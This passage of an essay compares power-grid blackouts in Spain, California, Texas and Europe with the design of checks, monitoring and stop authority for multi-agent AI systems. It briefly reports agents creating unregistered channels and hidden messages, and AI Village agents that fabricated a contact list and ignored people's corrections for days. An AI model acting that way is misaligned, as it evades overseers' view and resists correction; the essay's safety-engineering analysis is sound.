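If the limit had been 420 kilovolts and the disconnection voltages had stayed the same, operators would have had 15 to 20 kilovolts of margin. That margin alone might not have prevented the blackout, since the first disconnection happened when the voltage on the transmission side was below 418 kilovolts.

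### What the operators had checked

On the evening of April 27, a generating unit in Andalusia that should have helped control voltage all the next day became unavailable. Another unit replaced it overnight. On the morning of April 28, before the blackout, Red Eléctrica ran a security assessment and concluded that the grid did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to the panel's 2025 presentation. EPRI notes that fewer large plants controlled voltage that day than on any earlier day of the year.

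It is hard to judge whether that assessment was careless or reasonable given the information available. In a statement on its report, Red Eléctrica said its daily calculations always assume that every plant meets its obligations. If some conventional plants regularly absorbed less reactive power than they should have, the model would have overstated the grid's ability to hold the voltage down. Citing the panel's final report, pv magazine reported that the operators also had no real-time display of the difference between the reactive power they required and what plants supplied. Such a display would have worked like the residuals in state estimation, and a large difference would have shown the operators that their model was wrong.

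EPRI's review, written before the final report appeared, found no information in the available documents on which contingency-analysis tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed that day. It is therefore unclear whether the software predicted the voltage rise and the operators missed the warning, or the software predicted nothing unusual.

The operators may also have acted faster than their software could analyze the results. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. In one 10-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. Contingency-analysis tools typically run every five to 15 minutes. Even with a five-minute cycle, operators would have taken about 12 actions between one analysis and the next, so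 each result would have been out of date.

Operators usually leave time between actions because some effects are delayed. For example, transformers in local networks may take a minute or more to adjust, and their adjustments then affect the main grid. Waiting is also risky when an oscillation is growing, however, and EPRI accepts that rapid switching can be unavoidable in an emergency.

The blackout was preceded by warning signs. On April 22, voltages in the southwest rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and passed 440 kilovolts in places, and some customers connected directly to the main network lost power. On the morning of the blackout, a rapid voltage rise shortly after 11:00 disconnected two of the railway operator's transformers. Red Eléctrica later called this a possible prelude to the disconnections that followed, but also maintained that nothing significant had happened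 before noon. EPRI warned of "normalization of deviance", in which people stop reacting to violations that have done no serious harm so far.

### Did the events go beyond N-1?

Red Eléctrica argues that no operator could have planned for this blackout, because the circumstances "far exceeded" the N-1 criterion. Its report numbers the events from N-1 to N-12, starting with the two oscillations, then conventional plants that absorbed too little reactive power, and finally a series of plant disconnections.

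This way of counting is questionable because N-1 counts initiating events, and any losses that follow from one belong to the same contingency. If losing one plant brings down the grid, the grid has failed the test, however many other plants disconnect as a result. Red Eléctrica describes each disconnection as raising the voltage and causing others, so most of the later entries may be consequences of the earlier ones. The oscillations and the missing reactive power were separate problems, but both preceded the first major disconnection, so they were part of the state that the operator had to secure. Investigators could settle the question by simulating the loss of the Granada plants alone at 12:32:57, using the plants' real protection settings.

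In a presentation, Red Eléctrica compared the real events with a simulation in which the conventional plants followed the voltage-control rules. In the simulation, Spain stayed connected to France and in step with the European grid. This is evidence that the plants' performance mattered, but Red Eléctrica has an interest in the result. APD's *Blackout of 28-A* lists possible infringements by both Red Eléctrica and several generating companies.

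The companies blame Red Eléctrica. Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025) describes a study for the utilities' association. The study attributes the blackout to a lack of capacity to absorb reactive power and to poor management by the operator. EPRI explicitly declined to assign blame, but its emphasis on voltage control and switching decisions suits the companies that paid for its review.

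The panel's explanation fits the evidence best. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told reporters there was "no single cause", according to Euronews. The panel included members from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, but experts from unaffected operators led it, and it did not have to decide who was liable. Its account also explains why each side can point to real failures by the other. Plants absorbed too little reactive power, and the operator ran a grid that depended on a few plants and on reactors that people had to switch by hand.

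### When one agent's fix uses up another margin

The remedies reduced the oscillations the operators were watching, but they also used up part of the voltage margin. Specialized AI agents can easily cause similar side effects, because each has its own measure of success. The following example uses invented figures to illustrate this.

A company's website runs on 15 copies of the same program. Each copy keeps 20 connections open to a shared database, which accepts at most 500. The copies use 300 connections, leaving 200 spare. When the website becomes slow, a scaling agent raises the number of copies to 24. Pages load quickly again, and the agent reports success. But the copies now use 480 connections, leaving only 20 spare.

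An hour later, the coding agent releases a new version. To avoid an interruption, it starts three new copies before stopping any old ones. The 27 copies need 540 connections, so the database refuses 40 of them, and some pages fail or load slowly. The scaling agent responds to the slow pages by starting more copies, which need still more connections, so the response makes the cause of the failure worse, as it did in Spain.

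A gate that tested the scaling agent's request only against response time and server load would have approved it. The gate needs to predict the effect on every margin it knows about. If Mⱼ(x) is the amount left before limit j in state x, and Rⱼ is the reserve the company wants to keep, the gate would release action a only if

Mⱼ(f̂(x, a)) ≥ Rⱼ for every limit j

where f̂ is again the gate's model. Here the company would keep 60 connections in reserve, enough for a release. The scaling agent could then run 22 copies, which use 440 connections, but not 24.

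Blocking the fix isn't always acceptable. The Spanish operators gave damping the highest priority because an oscillation can itself bring down a grid. In such cases, it is better to combine the fix with an action that restores the other margin. EPRI suggests that hydroelectric plants, many of which start quickly, could have improved both damping and voltage control, and notes that the public reports did not discuss why the operators hadn't used them. In the software example, the company could first make the copies share connections and then add more copies.

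Emergency procedures are well suited to advance testing. The operators had agreed on the damping protocol long before April 2025, so there was time to simulate all its steps together, with few plants controlling voltage and the reactors already disconnected. The public record doesn't make clear whether anyone did this. A company could likewise run its agents' standard responses to slow pages, full disks or suspected intrusions in a copy of its systems, and record how each response changes every quantity it can measure. The gate would then have a record of the usual side effects before an emergency began.

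The checker could limit how many untested actions agents may take between one completed analysis and the next, with a stricter limit for actions whose effects arrive slowly. It should also measure what each safeguard does. If the company relies on a maintenance agent to close unused connections, the checker should count how many connections the agent closes instead of assuming that it follows its instructions.

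None of this protects a margin that is missing from the checker's list. The best chance of finding such a margin may be a minor incident, like the voltage surge of April 22 or the loss of the railway's transformers. If the database briefly refuses a few connections during a routine release, someone should add the connection limit to the list that day, even if no customer noticed.

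## Checking across organizations and industries: the blackouts of 2011 and 2021

A margin can also be missing from a checker's list because it belongs to somebody else. On September 8, 2011, an Arizona utility lost one line, transformers in a neighboring utility's territory overloaded, and 11 minutes later San Diego had no power. In February 2021, Texas utilities cut off customers to save the grid, and some of those customers produced the gas that power plants needed. The operators had left these connections out of their studies. Studies of AI agents could leave out similar connections if the agents belong to different teams or companies.

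### Eleven minutes in 2011

Power reached San Diego from the rest of the western grid by three parallel routes. The southern route was a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona, and the northern route was five 230-kilovolt lines past the San Onofre nuclear plant. The third route, between them, was made up of smaller lines that belonged mainly to the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility in the California desert, and to a federal power agency.

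In a joint investigation, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC (2012) traced the blackout to a technician who was isolating a bank of capacitors at an Arizona substation. The technician wrote the time of a completed step beside the wrong line of the checklist and so skipped the next two steps. An arc formed across a switch, and at 3:27:39 p.m. the 500-kilovolt line disconnected. It had been carrying 1,391 megawatts, well below its limit of about 1,800. It had also failed as recently as July 7 without causing a cascade.

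The power moved to the other two routes. At San Onofre, an automatic scheme would cut off the northern route if the combined current on its five lines stayed above 8,000 amps. The table gives that current after each event.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Current on the five lines (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27:39 | The line from Arizona disconnects | 5,900 |
| 3:27:49 | A gas turbine in Mexico shuts down | 6,200 |
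| 3:28:16 | Two IID transformers in the Coachella Valley disconnect | 6,600 |
| 3:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer disconnects, and 444 megawatts of load follow | 7,200, after a peak of 7,800 |
| 3:35:40 to 3:37:41 | Transformers and a power plant around Yuma, Arizona, disconnect | 7,800 |
| 3:37:55 | A line in southern IID disconnects | 8,400 |
| 3:37:58 | An automatic scheme shuts down 432 megawatts of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
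| 3:38:02 | The same scheme disconnects IID from San Diego | 8,700 |
| 3:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts off the northern route | – |

The isolated area collapsed within another 17 seconds. About 2.7 million customers in California, Arizona and Mexico lost power, some for up to 12 hours. A customer is generally one meter, so probably two or three times as many people lost power.

FERC and NERC counted more than 100 notable events in those 11 minutes but still concluded that the grid had failed the N-1 test, because the loss of a single line had started the cascade. Red Eléctrica's counting method, which reached N-12 for the Iberian blackout, would have made the 2011 blackout look far less preventable.

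### Equipment outside the studies

The two Coachella Valley transformers failed within 40 seconds. Each had a normal rating of 150 megavolt-amperes, a unit that combines real and reactive power, and an emergency rating of 165. Each was carrying about 125 before the line failed and about 195 just afterward, so each had taken on roughly 5 percent of the line's 1,391 megawatts. Treating the two units as equal, the N-1 test for each transformer would have been

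125 + 0.05 × 1,391 ≈ 195 > 165

An operator whose list included these transformers could have predicted the overload and started more generation near San Diego. After the line failed, there was no time to act, because IID had set the transformers to disconnect at about 191.

Most studies left out the transformers because of their voltage. US reliability rules generally applied to equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. These transformers connected IID's 230-kilovolt lines to a 92-kilovolt network, so they didn't count as part of the main grid, even though the 92-kilovolt network ran parallel to it. None of IID's neighbors included that network in their next-day studies.

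The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversaw reliability across the western grid, did have the transformers in its model. But it had not marked them for monitoring, and its estimates of the next day's power trades were too inaccurate for its study to show the overload. After the blackout, WECC repeated the study with the actual trades, and the overload appeared.

IID studied its own transformers but had the wrong data for the grid around them. Its study assumed the region had its full summer generation, over 1,000 megawatts more than was available. A plant in Mexico of more than 600 megawatts was down for maintenance, and California's system operator had posted the outage on its public website. WECC knew about the outage too, but companies that submitted entries to its outage database could not read one another's.

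A more complete model might not have been enough. Forty-four minutes before the line failed, IID's contingency software calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other until it disconnected. The operator wasn't watching the display, and the alarms made no sound. IID now requires its operators to keep the results on screen.

### Automatic schemes nobody had studied together

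The two automatic schemes in the last rows of the table operated as they were set to. The one between IID and San Diego was meant to protect a transformer at IID's El Centro substation, but that transformer was at only 38 percent of its normal rating when the scheme operated. The scheme first shut down generators in Mexico that were supplying San Diego, which then drew more power through San Onofre. In the investigators' simulation, disconnecting only the line to IID would have lowered the current at San Onofre to about 7,730 amps, below the setting of the scheme there. IID would still have collapsed, but San Diego would probably have kept its power.

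The San Onofre scheme had never operated before, and its owner, Southern California Edison, had not studied how it would affect other equipment. After the scheme operated, both of the plant's reactors shut down, although they were still connected to the healthy part of the grid. No organization was monitoring the 8,000-amp limit. California's system operator believed it had 30 minutes to reduce the flow and ordered small power plants to start, which would take 10 to 20 minutes.

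San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 megawatts of load in two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. Since 8,000 amps corresponded to about 3,100 megawatts, that would have lowered the current by roughly 620 amps, from the final reading of 8,700 to about 8,080. Even a prompt cut of that size might have been slightly too small.

A similar conflict occurred in Baja California, where automatic load shedding disconnected 512 megawatts of load, but the falling frequency shut down 590 megawatts of generation at almost the same time. The area therefore needed more power from San Diego than before.

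According to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*, the investigation led to 27 recommendations, and NERC's president wrote to WECC about eight broader concerns. The recommendations included sharing next-day studies, modeling equipment of any voltage that can affect the main grid, and studying automatic schemes together. WECC also began monitoring the Coachella Valley transformers.

### Gas and electricity in February 2021

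The missing equipment in 2011 belonged to other electric utilities, but in 2021 part of the problem lay in another industry, natural gas. Gas-fired power plants need a steady supply of fuel, and many of the wells and processing plants that provide it need electricity.

An Arctic front reached Texas and its neighbors in the second week of February 2021. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), ERCOT had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation unavailable, equal to nearly half of its record winter load, for more than two days. Early on February 15, the grid's frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 megawatts of generation from disconnecting automatically. That loss could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. The operators ordered utilities to cut power to customers, and the cuts reached 20,000 megawatts that evening.

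More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

The load shedding also cut power to some of the gas industry. ERCOT decided how much load to shed, and local utilities chose which circuits to disconnect. The utilities had lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, but most of the gas production and processing facilities that the investigators surveyed were not on them. ERCOT had not expected its orders to reduce the fuel supply of the power plants on its grid.

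This feedback should not be taken as the cause of the emergency. The investigators counted 4,124 cases in which a generating unit in Texas or the neighboring areas shut down, reduced its output or failed to start.

| Cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Frozen equipment | 44.2% |
| Gas supply | 27.3% |
| Mechanical or electrical faults, more common as temperatures fell | 21.1% |
| Other fuels | 4.1% |
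| Everything else | 3.3% |

Many plants weren't ready for the cold. In 81 percent of the cases due to freezing, the temperature was above the minimum that the owner said the unit was designed for. FERC and NERC had recommended better preparation after a similar freeze in 2011, but more than 40 percent of the owners they questioned in Texas and the southern part of MISO had not adopted their specific advice.

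Gas supplies also began failing before the load shedding started. By February 14, 60 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had already experienced an outage or a reduction in output. Loss of electricity, including from power lines brought down by ice, explains a little over a fifth of the decline in gas production. If lost gas production reduced generation in proportion, loss of electricity at gas facilities would account for only about 6 percent of all the cases in the table. This estimate is rough because the cases differed in size and some gas shortages resulted from the plants' contracts. The investigators could not determine how much of the loss came from load shedding alone.

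Even a weak feedback can matter to an operator who has to decide how much load to shed. Suppose the grid is short by S megawatts, and each megawatt of load shed removes another g megawatts of gas-fired generation. The operator then has to shed another gS megawatts, then g²S, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is

S + gS + g²S + … = S / (1 − g)

For a shortage of 1,000 megawatts, the total load shed is 1,111 megawatts if g is 0.1 and 2,000 if g is 0.5. If g is 1 or more, shedding load can never close the gap. These figures use an average g, but g varies widely between circuits. Cutting 5 megawatts at a processing plant that supplies fuel for 500 megawatts of generation gives that circuit a g of 100, so protecting a few such circuits could remove most of the feedback.

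### How far Texas connected the two systems

In June 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which created a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities that serve power plants. The law also required regulators to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical customers, a status open only to facilities prepared to operate in a weather emergency. It required load-shedding drills too. That October the state's utility regulator ordered power plants to complete winter preparations by December 1.

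Utilities can use the map to see which circuits to leave connected, but it does not show how much generation the grid would lose if a particular gas facility failed. Calculating that would take a joint simulation of gas and power flows, which none of these measures required.

FERC and NERC recommended a simpler connection between the two industries. Before a cold spell, each plant's owner would consider the plant's fuel contracts and estimate what percentage of its capacity the grid operator could rely on. Earlier planning had generally assumed that gas plants could run at full capacity even without guaranteed fuel. The Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid north of Texas, had counted on nearly 30,000 megawatts of gas-fired generation that winter. At the worst point, gas supply problems made more than 15,000 megawatts of that unavailable.

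A percentage for each plant still doesn't account for failures that affect many plants together, such as when one pipeline serves them all. The investigators suggested that regulators consider this when deciding how much capacity to credit to each plant. They also proposed a forum to discuss whether somebody could collect gas information by region and share it with grid operators. In November 2021, operators' calculations therefore accounted for the links between gas and electricity less fully than the written proposals did.

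### Tracing connections among AI agents

Blaming the 2011 blackout on the technician would be an example of what *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) calls the "person approach". The paper contrasts this with a "system approach", which accepts that errors will happen and changes the surroundings so that they do less harm. For AI agents, the person approach mainly means retraining the model. Bellay and colleagues argue that developers should pay more attention to the connections between an agent and the system around it. They propose that agents consider the consequences of all their planned actions together, and what would happen if one of them failed. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well this would work.

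The two blackouts suggest a more detailed procedure for a company with many agents. It starts with a register of what each agent reads, what it changes and what it needs to keep running. The needs are easy to overlook, as Texas utilities overlooked the gas industry's need for electricity. This invented example has a similar loop:

| Agent or program | Reads or needs | Writes or changes |
|---|---|---|
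| Scheduling agent | Number of free servers, job priorities | Which jobs may run |
| Forecasting program | Server records, permission to run | Forecast of demand for servers |
| Purchasing agent | Forecast of demand, budget | Number of rented servers |

Software can use the register to trace connections. If Rᵢ is everything that agent i reads or needs, and Wᵢ is everything it writes or changes, the software draws an arrow from i to j whenever

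Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ ≠ ∅

which means that agent i changes something agent j depends on. It also flags any two agents for which Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ ≠ ∅, since they might undo each other's work.

Here the arrows form a loop from the scheduling agent to the forecasting program, then to the purchasing agent and back. When servers run short, the scheduling agent pauses low-priority jobs, including the forecasting program. The purchasing agent then relies on an old forecast, concludes that the company has too many servers, and returns some of them. The shortage gets worse, and the scheduling agent pauses more jobs.

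Experiments with language-model agents provide some evidence for tracing. OpenAgentFlow and the fixed-rule program in the trial with 14 business requests both caught most violations, partly by following data from one step to the next. Neither experiment tested whether tracing can find a loop that involves servers or money.

### Asking how each action could be unsafe

The arrows show where agents can affect one another, but most of those effects are harmless. To find the harmful ones, a company could use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram showing what each controller controls and the feedback it receives. They then consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table applies all four to the scheduling agent's power to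 pause jobs.

| Way an action can be unsafe | Scheduling agent | Example from the blackouts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is necessary | It pauses nothing, and the servers fail | Nobody told San Diego's utility to shed load |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | It pauses the forecasting program | Load shedding cut power to gas facilities |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pauses jobs only after the servers have slowed down | California's operator ordered plants to start that needed 10 to 20 minutes |
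| It ends too soon or lasts too long | It leaves jobs paused after the shortage ends | Texas utilities had trouble rotating the outages, so some customers stayed without power |

Analysts then look for the possible causes of each unsafe action and write a rule to prevent it. In this example, the rule is that the scheduling agent must not pause a program whose output another agent is using. STPA is useful because it doesn't assume that anything has broken. An N-1 test that removed the scheme between IID and San Diego would not have revealed the danger, because the scheme caused harm by working as designed.

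Bellay and colleagues list STPA as a keyword in their paper but don't carry out an analysis. The method also depends on people thinking of the right examples, and the number of control actions grows with every new agent and tool. A language model could draft the table, but people would have to check it, and the model might overlook the same dangers as the agents it analyzes.

### Testing pairs of agents

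Simulation can reveal harmful combinations that the analysts didn't think of. For each pair of agents, the company would run the same situation four times in a copy of its systems: with neither agent, with each one alone, and with both. If Y is a measure of harm, such as the number of late jobs, the interaction between agents A and B is

I = Y(both) − Y(A alone) − Y(B alone) + Y(neither)

If the agents' effects add up, I is zero. Suppose 40 jobs are late with neither agent, 25 with only the scheduling agent, 20 with only the purchasing agent, and 30 with both. Each agent helps on its own, and if their effects added up, the two together would leave only 5 jobs late. The interaction is 30 − 25 − 20 + 40 = 25 late jobs.

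Language models behave differently from run to run, so the company would have to repeat each test. If the number of late jobs typically varies by 10 between runs, 25 runs of each combination would estimate the interaction I with a standard error of 4, small enough to detect an interaction of 25. Runs with one agent or none can be reused for many pairs, so ten agents need 56 combinations (one with no agents, ten with one, and 45 with two), or 1,400 runs in total. The company can reduce this number by using the register to find and skip pairs with no path between them.

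The choice of starting conditions matters as much as the number of runs. On an ordinary day in 2011, the current at San Onofre was far below 8,000 amps, so a test of the two automatic schemes would probably have shown no interaction. They conflicted only after other equipment had failed. The company should also test each pair when servers are nearly full, the budget is almost spent or another agent has stopped. These tests can still miss a danger that arises only when three agents interact.

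### Learning from incidents and sharing data

After an incident, the company should replay it in the simulation. If the simulated agents don't produce the same failure, some connection is probably missing from the simulation. The 2011 investigators did this with a grid model, adjusting it until its flows closely matched the recordings from San Onofre. They could then test what would have happened with different relay settings or more generation. A replay of language-model agents won't match the original action for action, so the company would have to check whether the same kind of failure recurs in a reasonable share of runs.

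IID had received a January 2011 draft study suggesting that power could flow through its 92-kilovolt network when larger lines failed, but it did not reconsider how it studied its transformers. The company should also turn each warning into a test that must pass before agents receive new permissions, so that the warning is harder to forget.

All of this is harder when the agents belong to several companies. WECC tried to make data sharing easier with a standard confidentiality agreement, but fewer than 30 of about 100 organizations had signed it as the investigators were finishing their report. Companies with competing AI agents may be even less willing to share.

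Companies could start by sharing the kinds of facts that were missing in 2011, such as planned outages, capacity limits and automatic responses. A supplier might disclose that its sales agent cancels all unpaid orders when its payment system is down, without revealing how it sets prices. A customer could then test what its own purchasing agent would do if hundreds of its orders were cancelled at once.

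### Channels missing from the register

The procedure cannot find a channel that nobody has registered. The tracing software and the STPA diagram won't show it, and the simulated copy probably won't contain it. IID's 92-kilovolt network carried about 12 percent of the lost line's power whether or not the neighbors' studies included it. After the company has finished its register, agents may also create channels themselves, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board.

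A company can reduce this problem by blocking every connection that isn't in the register. An agent that needs a new tool would then fail visibly until somebody added the connection. Blocking connections wouldn't stop agents from sending hidden messages through permitted channels, such as the wording of a shared document.

Monitoring may help find unregistered channels. If two agents with no registered connection repeatedly change their behavior within seconds of each other, the company could pause one and see whether the other still changes. If it does, both may be reacting to the same outside event. If the other agent stops changing, there is probably a channel between them, though the test doesn't show where. Agents that rarely use a channel might never produce a pattern clear enough to notice.

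## Acting on a failed check and testing the checker itself

A failed check only helps if somebody acts on it. In 2011, software at the Imperial Irrigation District (IID) predicted a dangerous overload 44 minutes before the blackout began, but the operator wasn't watching the display. Grid operators decide in advance which responses to try, in what order and on whose authority. They also prepare for the checker to fail. A company with many AI agents would need similar plans, and a way to measure how often its checker is wrong.

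### Responses in order of cost

Operators normally try the cheapest response first. The table lists the main ones, with typical times.

| Response | Who orders it | How quickly it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch lines or adjust transformers | The system operator | Usually within minutes | Almost none |
| Redispatch power plants | The system operator, under contracts with the plants' owners | 15 minutes or more | More expensive power |
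| Use reserves | Automatic controls first, then the system operator | Seconds for the first reserves, minutes for the rest | Payments for keeping capacity ready |
| Apply a prepared automatic response | Nobody at the time, because engineers set it in advance | Often under a second | Lost generation or a divided grid |
| Disconnect customers | Automatic relays, or the system operator through local utilities | Under a second for relays, minutes for people | Homes and businesses lose power |

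According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's transmission operators at the time, German law required operators to try measures with no direct cost before paying for redispatch or reserves. They could disconnect customers, or give direct orders to any power plant, only if they had used up those measures or had too little time for them.

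Time can matter more than cost. A response to an overload is useful only if it takes effect before the overload causes a failure. Redispatch is cheaper than disconnecting customers but much slower, so an operator who waits may lose the cheaper option.

### The European disturbance of November 4, 2006

On the evening of November 4, 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a new cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, could reach the sea. Half an hour later, the grid of continental Europe split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

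The shipyard had originally asked for the passage to take place at 1 a.m. on November 5. E.ON Netz and two neighboring operators, RWE TSO in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, tested that plan and agreed to reduce electricity trade across the border during those hours. On November 3, the shipyard asked to move the passage forward by three hours. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed but didn't tell its neighbors until 7 p.m. the next day. The auction rules did not allow the operators to reduce trade at such short notice.

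At 9:29 p.m., E.ON Netz calculated the present flows and found no violation. Its staff then assumed from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule once the line was out. RWE TSO ran an N-1 test that didn't include failures inside E.ON Netz's grid. E.ON Netz's control center had no software to run N-1 tests automatically.

E.ON Netz switched off the line's two circuits at 9:38 and 9:39. Much of the power moved to a line between E.ON Netz's Landesbergen substation and RWE TSO's Wehrendorf substation. E.ON Netz's protection would disconnect that line at 3,000 amps, but RWE TSO's would do so at 2,100. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers didn't know about the lower setting. RWE TSO said it had supplied the figure in 2003 and mentioned the settings again by telephone that evening.

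Investigators later calculated that, as soon as the Ems line was out, losing either of two other lines would have pushed the current above 2,100 amps. The grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but nobody had run the calculation that would have shown this.

At 10:08, after the current had risen further, RWE TSO asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz's staff decided to join two busbars (metal bars that connect lines) at the Landesbergen substation. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 amps, but they didn't simulate the change or consult RWE TSO. Joining the busbars raised the current by 67 amps instead. The line disconnected two seconds later, and the grid split within another 15 seconds.

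The dispatchers knew which power plants could have relieved the line. About 31 minutes passed between the switching and the failure, twice as long as E.ON Netz needed for redispatch. But the dispatchers saw no immediate need to redispatch until 10:07, and by then it would have taken too long.

UCTE doesn't count the busbar decision as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure. The decision still shows a weakness in ranking responses by cost. A rule that puts free measures first encourages operators to try them in a hurry, so it should also require operators to run a calculation before using them. UCTE recommended that operators regularly simulate their remedies and run N-1 tests automatically.

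After the split, western Europe was short of about 9,000 megawatts, and its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. The fastest reserves could supply only about 2,050 megawatts. The fall stopped because relays automatically disconnected customers, which accounted for most of the roughly 17,000 megawatts of demand the area lost. Operators then called on nearly 17,000 megawatts of slower reserves, and the frequency returned to normal within about 20 minutes.

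### Authority to stop an agent

For AI agents, the least disruptive response to a failed check is usually to delay or shrink an action. The company might also have reserves, such as idle servers or unspent money. A prepared response could revoke an agent's credentials or restore an earlier version of a file, and the last resort would be to stop a whole group of agents. The gate could delay actions on its own. Someone on duty should be able to order the more drastic steps without finding a manager first, because there may not be time to find one. This division of authority is an inference from grid practice.

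Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government that doesn't commit the government to any policy. They warn against arrangements in which people can approve actions but cannot meaningfully intervene. Reviewers should be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, undo actions that have not yet taken full effect, and switch to manual operation.

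Advice alone may not be enough. One of their examples comes from AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, where one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. They stopped only when a person intervened.

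An order must also reach agents that are already working. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with a limit of $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a long negotiation, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, agrees to a price above the new limit. Agents should therefore check their authority again before every important action. Stopping an agent should also stop any other agents it has started, or they may continue without supervision.

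### When the checker is down

A grid without a working checker can be in danger even if every line is in service, because the operator no longer knows whether the grid would survive a failure. The operator first has to notice that the checker has stopped working. A simple timer can help by sounding an alarm through a separate system whenever the checker hasn't produced a valid result for, say, ten minutes.

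The operator can then fall back on conservative limits that engineers calculated in advance. In the triangle with normal ratings of 100 megawatts and emergency ratings of 120, the N-1 rule allowed plants A and B to produce 120 megawatts together. Without a checker, one of the two lines into the city might already be out without anyone knowing. The other line would have to carry everything within its normal rating, so the limit would fall to 100. This would raise the cost of the cheapest plan from $9,600 to $10,400 an hour. The lower limit would protect against one unnoticed line failure, but not a second.

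Large operators also keep a backup control center at another site. The backup protects against a fire or a broken data link at the main center, but not against a fault that both centers share. In 2003 FirstEnergy's backup server took over the frozen alarm program and soon failed too. A backup for an agent checker should therefore include a separate, simpler program, perhaps one that only adds up spending and server load.

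Neighbors need to know about the outage so they can watch shared lines, run calculations for the affected operator and postpone risky work of their own. In 2006, earlier notice of the ship's new schedule would have given RWE TSO and TenneT more time to test it. Most operators also didn't learn until the next day that the grid had split into three parts.

If an agent checker failed, the gate could keep approving small, reversible actions up to a fixed total and hold the rest. The company would notify its staff and any outside companies whose agents depend on its own. Earlier approvals should expire after a few minutes, because the conditions they were based on may have changed.

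### Why stopping everything can be harmful

Many small generators disconnect automatically when the frequency is abnormal. In Europe in 2006, whether this was safe depended on what the rest of the grid needed. In western Europe, generators with a total output of 10,900 megawatts shut down, which more than doubled the original shortage. Northeastern Europe had a surplus of about 10,000 megawatts, so it initially helped when wind farms producing about 6,100 megawatts disconnected. But minutes later the wind farms began to reconnect automatically, which added to the surplus and overloaded lines.

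The same is true of agents. The table gives invented examples.

| Agent's work | Effect of a sudden stop | Better default |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering new supplies | The supplies arrive later | Stop at once |
| Installing software on a group of servers | Some servers have the new version and others the old one | Return all servers to the old version, then stop |
| Repairing one of two database links | The link stays out of service | Restore the link, then stop |
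| Adding servers as traffic rises | The website may fail | Let a simple program take over |
| Blocking an attack on the network | The attacker may get back in | Keep the blocks in place and call a person |

Suppose there is a probability p that an agent is faulty. If a faulty agent would do harm H by continuing, and stopping the agent would itself do harm S, stopping is the better choice when

pH > S

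If a faulty scaling agent could do $200,000 of damage and stopping it would cost $50,000 in lost sales, the company should stop it only when the chance of a fault is above 25 percent. Stopping the agent that orders supplies costs almost nothing, so even a weak suspicion justifies it.

Restarting also needs a plan. After the 2006 split, seven attempts to reconnect the western and northeastern grids failed before one succeeded. E.ON Netz's devices closed a connection only if the frequencies differed by at most 0.5 hertz. Several of its attempts met that condition, but the lines still disconnected, so passing a local test did not guarantee that the grids would stay connected.

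UCTE nevertheless defended the decision to let each operator try on its own. Central coordination would have taken longer, and the overloaded northeastern grid could have split again in the meantime. But this independence also let some local utilities reconnect customers while the frequency was still too low. This suggests that a central checker for agents should decide in advance which recovery steps an agent may take alone and which must wait for permission.

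### Three proposals for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that groups of agents operate in a controlled market with monitored connections to the outside world. Circuit breakers would respond to warning signs such as a sudden increase in transactions or one group taking over a resource. The response could escalate from higher fees or rate limits for a few agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume once the problem had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

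The difficulty is deciding what counts as essential. Texas utilities misjudged this in 2021 when they cut power to some of the gas facilities that supplied power plants.

The market would also have rules to discourage harm before an emergency. For example, an agent would pay a fee for filling a shared database with redundant text, which makes it less useful to others. Before a high-risk task, an agent would have to deposit money, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had been malicious or negligent. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the risk of complex actions in advance may not yet be possible. Fees seem better suited to ordinary congestion than to emergencies, because an agent can pay and carry on.

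*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on tools that a circuit breaker would need. Each running copy of an agent would have its own identifier, which the company could link to a legally responsible person or organization. Other tools would let people report incidents and undo an agent's actions. Identifiers are useful only if others recognize them, but a company can benefit from being able to undo mistakes even if no one else can.

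Undoing an action works well for a mistaken change to internal records but not for an order that a supplier has already shipped. Chan and colleagues also leave open when to undo an action, which can be difficult to decide if other agents have already built on the result.

Reid and colleagues focus on who has the power to act. They distinguish three situations:

- One company governs all the agents, so it can stop any of them.
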